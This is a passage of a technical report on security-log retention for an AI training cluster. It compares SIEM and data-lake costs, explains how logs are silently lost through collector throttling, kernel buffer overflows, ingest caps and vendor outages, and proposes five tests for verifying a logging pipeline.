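Storing the logs for 30 months costs about 1.4% as much as ingesting them at the pay-as-you-go price. Cutting retention from 30 months to 12 would save about $5,500 a month. For an operator with a $645,000 ingest bill, sending 1% fewer logs to the SIEM would save slightly more than that, and negotiating a 10% discount would save more than ten times as much. Either change would harm an investigation less than losing 18 months of logs.

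The first few years cost less than this, because the archive takes 30 months to fill. After one year it would hold only 183 TB.

Keeping old logs searchable makes storage expensive. Sentinel's searchable tier can hold logs for up to two years, according to Security Boulevard. At $0.10 per gigabyte per month after the first 90 days, keeping the same 5 TB a day for that long would cost $320,000 a month. A manager who sees this price might understandably conclude that long retention is unaffordable.

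Elastic's published prices are also an exception, because ingest is so cheap that storing logs for 30 months costs about five times as much as sending them. But the storage price applies only to logs kept in Elastic's system, so moving older logs to compressed files elsewhere would remove most of the storage cost.

#### The storage shortages of 2026

Microsoft's list prices show no effect of the 2026 storage shortages, at least up to May. Gonzalez listed lake storage at $0.026 per gigabyte per month in July 2025, and Security Boulevard found the same price in May 2026. The lake ingestion price hadn't changed by October either. This is only one vendor, and a cloud company can delay a price rise while it still has disks it bought earlier. An operator that buys its own disks or tapes would notice a shortage sooner and should get a current quote.

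Even if the price of storage in the example tripled to $0.06 per gigabyte, storing 30 months of logs would cost $27,000 a month, still less than a tenth of the cost of Sentinel ingest with a commitment.

### What it costs to search the archive

Archival storage is cheap, but FedScoop's *Shared cyber services turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage* points out that archived logs are slower to check.

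Searching the lake costs $0.005 per gigabyte, based on the uncompressed size of the data. One pass through a year of the reference cluster's logs, at 20 TB a day, would cost $36,500. An investigation can easily take dozens of passes, because each result leads to another search. Fifty passes would cost $1.8 million.

Investigators rarely need to read everything, though. In the earlier example of the stolen key, they wanted every login by one engineer's account over 242 days. If the operator stores login records separately, that search covers 106 TB and costs $532. Searching for everything that account ran on the GPU servers would cost about $20,000, because the process records still come to about 16 TB a day after sampling. The operator can limit the cost of such searches years in advance by storing each kind of record separately and dividing it by date.

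Large searches may also cost less when billed by the hour. Microsoft lets customers run their own analysis programs on lake data for $0.15 per processor core per hour, on up to 80 cores. If each core read 100 MB of compressed logs a second, 80 cores would search those process records in about 23 hours for under $300. That speed is an assumption. At a tenth of it, the search would still cost less than $3,000 but would take more than nine days, and investigators trying to find out whether an intruder is still inside would probably pay the $20,000 instead.

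Searching in the lake isn't always enough, because alert rules and the faster search tools work only on data in the searchable tier. Customers can copy results back to that tier, but each terabyte would cost $4,300 at the pay-as-you-go price, so analysts should narrow the results first.

Tape takes longer to read. A year of logs at 20 TB a day would come to 730 TB after ten-to-one compression. At an assumed 400 MB a second, one drive would take about three weeks to read it all, and ten drives would take about two days. Investigators would also need 730 TB of free disk space to hold the data. Tape is therefore better for a second copy, or for logs older than those in the main archive, than for the only copy of last year's logs.

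After an intrusion, an AI company should search its log archive on separate machines that it keeps for the purpose or has arranged to rent quickly. Oak Ridge borrows time on its supercomputers for large analyses, and an AI company's thousands of servers could also speed up a search. But the intruder might still control those servers, and the archive contains records the intruder would want to read or change.

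### When an archive turns out to be useless

Keeping a record for 30 months is useful only if investigators can still read it. If they couldn't read one archive in ten, a plan's 90% coverage would fall to 81%.

#### Changed formats

Software updates rename fields and change their meaning. A search for an account may have to look for "user" in this year's records and "uid" in those from two years ago, and the "uid" may be a number that could only be matched to a name using a list deleted long ago. Shin and colleagues start work on a new data set by writing a data dictionary that explains what each measurement means, how often the machine takes it and how often it fails. They describe expensive efforts to find the vendor's engineers who could explain the measurements. An investigator who starts two years later may find that those engineers have left. The dictionary, the parser and the lists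 of accounts take up hardly any space, so they can be stored with each month's logs.

#### Lost encryption keys

An archive should be encrypted, but losing the key then means losing the logs. A company that changes its key every year needs three or four keys to read 30 months of records, and the staff who manage keys may see no reason to keep the old ones. An intruder can also make logs unreadable by deleting their key, which is much easier than deleting hundreds of terabytes. The operator should keep a copy of every key offline, away from the cluster's administrators.

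#### Deletion by an intruder

Intruders such as Volt Typhoon delete log entries that would expose them. According to Help Net Security, CISA wants agencies to treat logging systems as critical to security because a compromise can "blind detection" and "corrupt evidence". Immutable storage is the obvious defence, provided the archive belongs to a separate account. Otherwise, an intruder who controls the company's main cloud account may be able to delete the archive by closing that account.

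Locking the archive also prevents the operator from deleting data written to it by mistake. If a stray profiling setting on one server wrote 69 TB to the archive in a day, the operator would have to store that data for the full 30 months. With ten-to-one compression and storage at $0.02 per gigabyte per month, this would cost about $4,100, which is a small cost for an archive that an intruder can't erase.

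#### Privacy

Security logs record when people work, where they connect from and which files they open. European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it for its purpose. Long dwell times are a good reason to keep login records for 30 months, but they don't justify keeping every field that contains a name. A locked archive makes compliance harder, because the company can't delete one person's records early, even if it later decides it should never have kept them.

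Barmettler says CISA's guidance asks agencies to apply such decisions, including removing sensitive details, at one controlled point in the pipeline. A company could replace names with codes at that point and keep the list that links the two under separate control. Investigators could still follow one account through the records and would need permission only to learn whose it was. The drawback is that the company would have to protect the list as well. Oak Ridge instead requires staff who want to use its operational data to apply to a committee, and the reviewers of each request include cyber security staff who look for personal information.

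### Three plans for the reference cluster

The plans below use the reference cluster's high case and Microsoft's list prices for East US.

In the first plan, all 43 TB of security logs a day go to Sentinel, which keeps them searchable for the included 90 days. The operator then deletes them. A company would get this plan by connecting everything and leaving the retention setting alone.

The second plan sends the same logs to Sentinel but follows the federal minimums of six months searchable and one year retrievable. Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector* suggests that private companies may come to treat these periods as a benchmark for reasonable retention. A company might choose them because they would be easy to defend in court, whether or not they match the behaviour of the intruders it faces.

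The third plan sends only the 1.4 TB a day chosen earlier to Sentinel, which keeps it for 90 days. The data lake keeps all 20 TB a day that remain after sampling, including unmodified copies of the SIEM's logs, for 30 months.

The budget includes four full searches of the lake each year. The coverage figures come from the exponential distributions in the section on dwell time.

| Yearly cost, in millions | 90 days searchable | Six months searchable, one year retrievable | Small searchable set, 30 months retrievable |
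|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel ingest | $33.6 | $33.6 | $1.2 |
| Extra searchable storage | – | $4.6 | – |
| Lake ingest and processing | – | – | $1.1 |
| Lake storage | – | $0.4 | $0.9 |
| Lake searches | – | $0.2 | $0.4 |
| **Total** | **$33.6** | **$38.8** | **$3.6** |
| Coverage, mean stay of 393 days | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Coverage, median stay of 122 days | 40% | 87% | 99% |

The third plan costs about a tenth as much as either of the others and preserves the record of entry far more often. Most of the saving comes from keeping bulky logs out of the SIEM. Someone has to maintain the rules that sort and sample the logs, but hiring two more engineers to do this at $500,000 each would raise the total to only $4.6 million.

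The first two plans keep every security log, while the third samples some of them, so the comparison slightly favors the third. Without sampling, the third plan would send 44 TB a day to the lake and cost $6.5 million, still less than a fifth of the cost of the first plan, which keeps the same records for a tenth as long.

The cost of longer retention can be separated from the savings on ingest by changing only how long the sampled logs are kept. If the operator kept the small set searchable for six months and the sampled logs retrievable for one year, it would pay about $3.0 million a year. Keeping the sampled logs for 30 months instead would raise this to $3.8 million. If intruders stay 393 days on average, the extra $0.8 million a year would cut the share of intrusions whose entry the operator misses from 40% to 10%. At the earlier assumption of $2 per GPU-hour, that is about 0.05% of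 what the cluster costs to run.

The best argument for the first plan is that it might catch intruders sooner, because its alert rules can check every process on every GPU server, while the third plan's rules apply only to the small set. The coverage figures assume that both plans take equally long to discover an intruder, which may be wrong. But to match the third plan's coverage with 90 days of logs, the first would have to cut intruders' mean stay from 393 days to 39. More process records are unlikely to do that on their own against intruders who log in with valid keys or hide on unmonitored appliances. An operator that wants both earlier detection and the third plan's coverage could run some detection rules on the full stream before it reaches the lake.

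Another vendor's prices would change the totals a lot. At Elastic's lowest published prices, the first plan would cost $2.6 million, less than the third plan costs at Microsoft's prices. The third plan would cost about $0.5 million with the small set in Elastic and the rest in the operator's own compressed files at $0.02 per gigabyte, plus the cost of engineers and searches. It would still be cheaper than the first plan if engineers and searches cost less than about $2 million.

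In the low case, sending all 1.6 TB a day to Sentinel costs $1.4 million a year, and keeping an untouched copy of everything in the lake for 30 months adds only about $160,000. If a cluster's log volume turns out to be this low, the operator can have both complete searchable logs for 90 days and the longest of the three retention periods.

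## How logs are lost unnoticed, and how to test for it

The 90% coverage in the third plan assumes that every record the operator means to keep reaches the archive. But collectors stall, parsers break, and buffers (memory that holds records until the next program fetches them) fill up. The table lists the common causes of unplanned loss.

| Cause | What the operator sees | What an investigator later finds missing |
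|---|---|---|
| Collector starved of processor time | A running collector, with processor use flat at its limit | Records from the busiest servers at their busiest times |
| Full kernel buffer | Nothing, unless someone reads the kernel's count of lost records | Process and file records from a burst of activity |
| Full network buffer | Servers that have apparently sent everything | Scattered lines from many servers within the same few seconds |
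| Daily ingest cap | A bill within budget and perhaps one warning email | Everything between the cap and the next reset |
| Parser failure | The usual volume | Fields such as the source address, so searches miss the record |
| Late data | The usual daily total | No records, but the alert that should have fired |
| Flood from one source | High volume that looks healthy | Rare records, such as logins, that shared a buffer with the flood |

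### OpenAI's throttled collectors

Log collectors on OpenAI's busiest servers dropped logs when they ran out of processor time, according to CNCF. Linux can limit how much processor time a program gets in each fraction of a second, and it pauses any program that has used up its share. The collectors kept hitting this limit, and the team couldn't raise it because it had no spare capacity.

Fabian Ponce, an engineer on the team, ran perf, a Linux tool that shows where a program spends its time. He found that Fluent Bit was spending more time on stat calls, which request a file's size and other details, than on anything else, including text processing. These calls used about 35% of one server's processor cycles, according to the Pop Goes the Stack podcast *Logging for Giants*.

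The constant size checks mentioned earlier came from using inotify, a Linux feature that notifies a program when a file changes, but the notification doesn't include the amount of new text. OpenAI's programs often wrote their logs one line at a time, so each line could cause a notification, a size check and a read. The monitoring company groundcover points out that at 1,000 lines a second, this means 1,000 size checks a second for a single file.

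Ponce turned inotify off by changing one line of the configuration. The same file then needs one size check a second instead of 1,000. OpenAI tried the change on a test cluster before making it everywhere. groundcover says processor use halved on the most heavily loaded collectors and the 30,000 cores were freed at peak load, so the average saving may be smaller. Ponce, however, describes a 50% cut across the whole fleet. The change also eliminated OpenAI's biggest source of logs dropped through throttling.

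CNCF doesn't report how many lines OpenAI lost or whether any were security logs. The repair began with a search for wasted processor time, so a company with plenty to spare might have left the setting alone for years. Linux counts how often it pauses each container, and an operator can set an alarm on that count for every log collector.

### Full buffers inside Linux

When a program asks the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data, it makes a system call. Linux's audit system can write a record of each call to a buffer, which a separate program empties. The buffer overflows if records arrive faster than that program can save them, as *Ellipsis* (2022) explains.

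*Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) measured the losses with a script that made system calls at very high rates. The results below are for three recording tools on a physical server with 32 cores.

| Tool | Records lost, normal buffer | Records lost, largest usable buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Linux Audit | Nearly all | 99.4% |
| Sysdig | 98.9% | 88.1% |
| LTTng | About 60% | 52.1% |

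Larger buffers helped little. If records keep arriving faster than the tool can process them, a bigger buffer only takes longer to fill. Raising the buffer from 8 MB to 768 MB also slowed the test script by 35%.

All programs on a server share the recording tool, so one busy program can crowd out the records of the others. In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues ran two websites on one server, sent heavy traffic to one, and then broke into the other. With each of the three tools, at least 107 of 120 attempts left no record of the intruder's connection. Giving each website its own limit on processor time made almost no difference, because the records still went through the same tool.

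Sekar, Kimm and Aich got a different result for Linux Audit in *eAudit*. They ran programs that made a known number of system calls and counted the resulting records. Linux Audit lost no records but slowed the programs by a factor of five to eight. Sysdig lost more than 95% of records in the worst case. The two papers' results for Linux Audit probably differ because administrators can set it either to discard records when the buffer is full or to make programs wait. Waiting is the more disruptive choice on a GPU server, because one slow machine holds up the whole training job.

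These are stress tests, and most servers are much quieter. Datadog reports up to 5,000 relevant system calls a second on some of its workloads, whereas the high case for the reference cluster has about 100 process and flow records a second per server. Sysdig lost very few records when Sekar and colleagues tested it while compiling the Linux kernel, a job that makes few system calls for the processor time it uses. The danger for a training cluster is that an engineer diagnosing a slow job might turn on recording of every file read, and the extra records would then push out login and process records that use the same buffer.

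Sekar and colleagues avoided the losses mainly by handling records in batches. Passing each record separately to the logging program took about 3.7 microseconds on their 12-core machine. Their software gathers 100 records on each core before passing them on, and wakes the logging program once every eight batches, which cuts the time to about 0.01 microseconds per record. The software lost no records at 17 million system calls a second. It passes on the most important records immediately, such as program starts and changes of privilege, while file reads wait for a full batch.

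This software uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. Microsoft has also replaced Linux Audit with eBPF as an event source for its Linux security agent. But eBPF alone doesn't prevent losses. Tracee and Tetragon, two other tools that use it, dropped about 90% of records in one of Sekar and colleagues' tests.

### Losses on the way to the archive

Servers often send logs by UDP, a network protocol that doesn't confirm delivery. If the receiving machine's buffer is full, the machine discards the packet without notifying the sender. Slack's *Syscall Auditing at Scale* describes a safer setup in which servers send records immediately and save them to disk whenever delivery fails. GPU servers without disks would have to use memory instead. At the high case's average of 40 kB a second, 1 GB of memory would hold about seven hours of security logs.

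A daily ingest cap limits spending by making the SIEM reject data beyond a set volume. Suppose the operator normally sends 1.4 TB a day and caps ingest at 2 TB. A debug setting left on by mistake adds 100 GB an hour from midnight. The SIEM reaches the cap at about 12:40 p.m. and takes in nothing more until midnight, so alert rules have no new data for more than eleven hours. The operator can avoid this by capping only bulky sources and leaving logins uncapped. If the untouched copy branches off before the SIEM, investigators will still have the records later.

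Parser failures are harder to notice because the log volume stays the same. *Log Schema or Format Drift*, from FINOS, an open-source group in the finance industry, lists changes in log formats as a threat because they can cause incomplete ingestion and break existing searches. An alarm on the share of login records with an empty source address would catch the most damaging case within minutes.

Alert rules can miss late data. According to Pingoru's *Datadog Integration incident* (2025), an outage in March 2025 threatened to delay Microsoft 365 audit logs from reaching Datadog by about a day. If an alert rule runs every ten minutes and checks only events from the last ten minutes, it will never check a record that arrives a day late. Rules should instead select records by arrival time.

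### Microsoft's missing logs of September 2024

Late on 2 September 2024, some of Microsoft's internal monitoring agents began to fail when uploading logs. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* quotes a preliminary review in which Microsoft attributed the failures to a bug in the agents. Microsoft had triggered the bug by releasing a fix for a different one in its log collection service. It detected the problem on 5 September, but logs remained incomplete until 19 September.

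Customers had little chance of noticing the loss because their services kept running. Business Insider reported that Microsoft told customers the bug "only affected the collection of log events". cloudscout.one's *Multiple Services* (2024), an archive of Microsoft's notices, dates the notice to 3 October, a month after the loss began, and lists Entra, Microsoft's login service, among the affected products.

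Microsoft said it had rolled back the faulty change and notified all affected customers. But Cybersecurity Dive reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two customers that had lost data and hadn't heard from the company.

Microsoft described the logs as "partially incomplete". A partial gap is harder for investigators to notice than a complete one, because when some of a day's logins are recorded, they may take a missing login as evidence that nobody logged in. A company that uses Entra for access to its cluster could have found the gap by checking that every login recorded on its bastion host had a matching Entra record.

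### Five tests and their pass marks

CISA's *Logging Reference Architecture* includes two checklists, one for the design decisions behind a logging plan and one for whether the plan works. According to Help Net Security, the second covers whether the logs are usable, timely and detailed enough, whether their protections work, and whether the operator can tell when logging has degraded. Barmettler says CISA wants operators to build checks into the pipeline so that they find problems before an incident exposes them. Federal agencies have to explain their checks in plans due on 18 November 2026, a deadline reported in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026).

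An operator can answer the same questions with five tests, starting with the one that takes the least effort. The pass marks are suggestions for the reference cluster and don't come from CISA.

#### Compare counts at both ends

Each server numbers its records. If record 41,207 is followed in the archive by 41,215, seven are missing. Numbering can't reveal that a server has stopped sending altogether, so each server also reports how many records it created in each minute. For any server and period, the number lost is

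*L* = *G* − *D* − *K*,

where *G* is the number of records created, *D* the number that filters and sampling removed on purpose, and *K* the number in the archive, not counting duplicates. A server that starts 50 processes a second creates 4,320,000 process records a day. If the relay reports dropping 1,710,720 health-check records and the archive holds 2,566,080 records, 43,200 have disappeared, or 1% of the original number.

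The numbering has to begin in the kernel, because a collector can't number records it never received. Netdata's *Linux Audit Subsystem* describes a monitoring program that reads the kernel's audit status, which includes a count of lost records. Operators can also copy Sekar and colleagues' method by running a script that starts exactly 10,000 processes on a server and checking that 10,000 records arrive.

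An intruder with root access could renumber the records to hide a deletion. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the kernel updates a short cryptographic tag as it creates each record, then immediately overwrites the key. An intruder who takes over the server later can't recreate the tag for earlier records, so changes to them can be detected. The system lost almost no records under loads that made other logging systems lose 31% to 98%.

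The operator passes if it loses no records of logins, account changes or checkpoint reads in a month, and less than 0.1% of process and flow records on each server each day. The second limit applies to each server because an average across all 12,500 would hide one that had lost everything.

#### Plant test records and trace them

Counts can match even when the parser has put every address in the wrong field. The operator should create harmless events with known details and look for them in the queue, the SIEM, the archive and any second copy. A test account might log in, start a program, open a dummy checkpoint and connect to an outside address. The account has to actually do these things, because a line written directly into the collector would skip the kernel's buffer.

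If the pipeline loses records at random, the calculation is the same as for sampling. Planting about 300 records a day gives a 95% chance of detecting a 1% loss that day, because at least one planted record will probably be missing. The same chance of detecting a 0.1% loss requires about 3,000 a day.

Loss is harder to find when it is concentrated on a few busy servers than when it is spread evenly. Suppose the 25 busiest servers write 5% of all records and lose a fifth of them, so the cluster loses 1% of its records. A record planted on a randomly chosen server has only a 0.2% chance of being on one of those 25, and then a one in five chance of being lost. With 300 planted records, the chance of noticing the loss is 11%, compared with 95% if the same loss were spread evenly. Raising it to 95% would take about 7,500 planted records.

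Planted records are small, so the operator can use more of them. Planting one an hour on every server produces 300,000 a day, or 150 MB at 500 bytes each. In this example, about 120 would go missing, all from the same 25 servers. The records should be planted at random times, with an extra one at every job restart, because a record planted at a quiet moment is weak evidence of what is lost during a burst.

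The tests have to continue after a repair. Datadog's *Uncovering Agent Logging Gaps In Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of administrative event that Microsoft's tool for building AI agents failed to log in August and September 2025. Microsoft fixed all four by 5 October, but in March 2026 the tool was again not logging two of them consistently.

The test passes only if every planted login and checkpoint read reaches the SIEM within five minutes and the archive within a day, with the right values in the right fields, and the matching alerts fire. Planted records from sampled sources should survive at the intended rate. Nobody should write a filter that ignores the test account, since an intruder could then use that account unnoticed.

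#### Set alarms for silent sources

If ten of the 12,500 servers stop sending logs, total volume falls by 0.08%, which nobody would notice on a graph. Each server and appliance therefore needs its own alarm that goes off when its logs stop arriving. This is easy on GPU servers, because health checks should produce a log entry every minute even when the server is idle. Quieter devices, such as switches, can send a regular message to show that their logs are still getting through.

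Log sources can also fail silently at security companies. WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026) describes a background task that stopped delivering Microsoft 365 data properly to the company's monitoring service on 24 January. WatchGuard fixed the problem 56 hours later. It affected only some detections, but a customer without its own alarm would have depended on WatchGuard to notice.

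The operator can test the alarms by stopping the collector on a few randomly chosen machines without warning the staff on duty. An alarm should sound within 15 minutes for access, management and storage servers, and within an hour for GPU servers. The test should continue until the records flow again, because Microsoft's logs stayed incomplete for two weeks after it detected the problem. The operator should also compare the list of log sources with the company's inventory and network scans, because an alarm that sounds when a device stops sending logs will miss one that has never sent any.

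#### Time a restore from cold storage

Every quarter, staff should pick random dates across the 30 months and restore some files from each. They need to decrypt the files with the keys from that period, parse them and compare the record counts with those taken when the files were written. Planted records also help here, because staff know exactly which test logins each day should contain.

Checking only a handful of dates is too few. If one archived day in ten is unreadable, checking four days has only a 34% chance of finding an unreadable one, while checking 29 has a 95% chance. The check needs only a few files from each day, which keeps the cost low.

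At least one restore should be full-sized, such as every login by one account over a year. The operator passes if analysts can search those logins within one day and the process records within three days, and if the restored data includes every planted record. Both times should be measured from the request, because finding someone authorized to approve the restore can take longer than reading the data.

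#### Reconstruct a year-old intrusion

For the last test, a small team stages an intrusion. It logs in with a test key that stands in for a stolen one, creates a service account and copies a dummy checkpoint out of the cluster. The team writes down every step, seals the notes and removes the account. A year later, different staff learn only that the dummy checkpoint has appeared outside the company. They have to work out what happened from the retained logs, without asking colleagues or using backups.

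An operator that doesn't want to wait a year for its first result can start with a real maintenance visit from a year ago, if someone kept a detailed record of the work. This is a weaker test because staff may remember the visit, but it will reveal missing logs, lost keys and unreadable formats.

The operator passes if, within two weeks, the investigators identify the first login and its source address, the creation of the service account, and every file copied and its destination. They must also estimate the volume of data copied to within 10%, list the other servers the intruder could have reached, and say whether they can rule those servers out using the logs. The operator fails if the first login is missing, even if the staff explain everything else well. The operator also fails if the investigators confidently give a wrong answer, particularly if they mistake the oldest surviving record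 for the intruder's entry.

This test is especially hard for an operator that keeps logs for exactly one year. The record of the first login is due for deletion on the day the exercise begins, so staff can save it only if they stop automatic deletion within hours.
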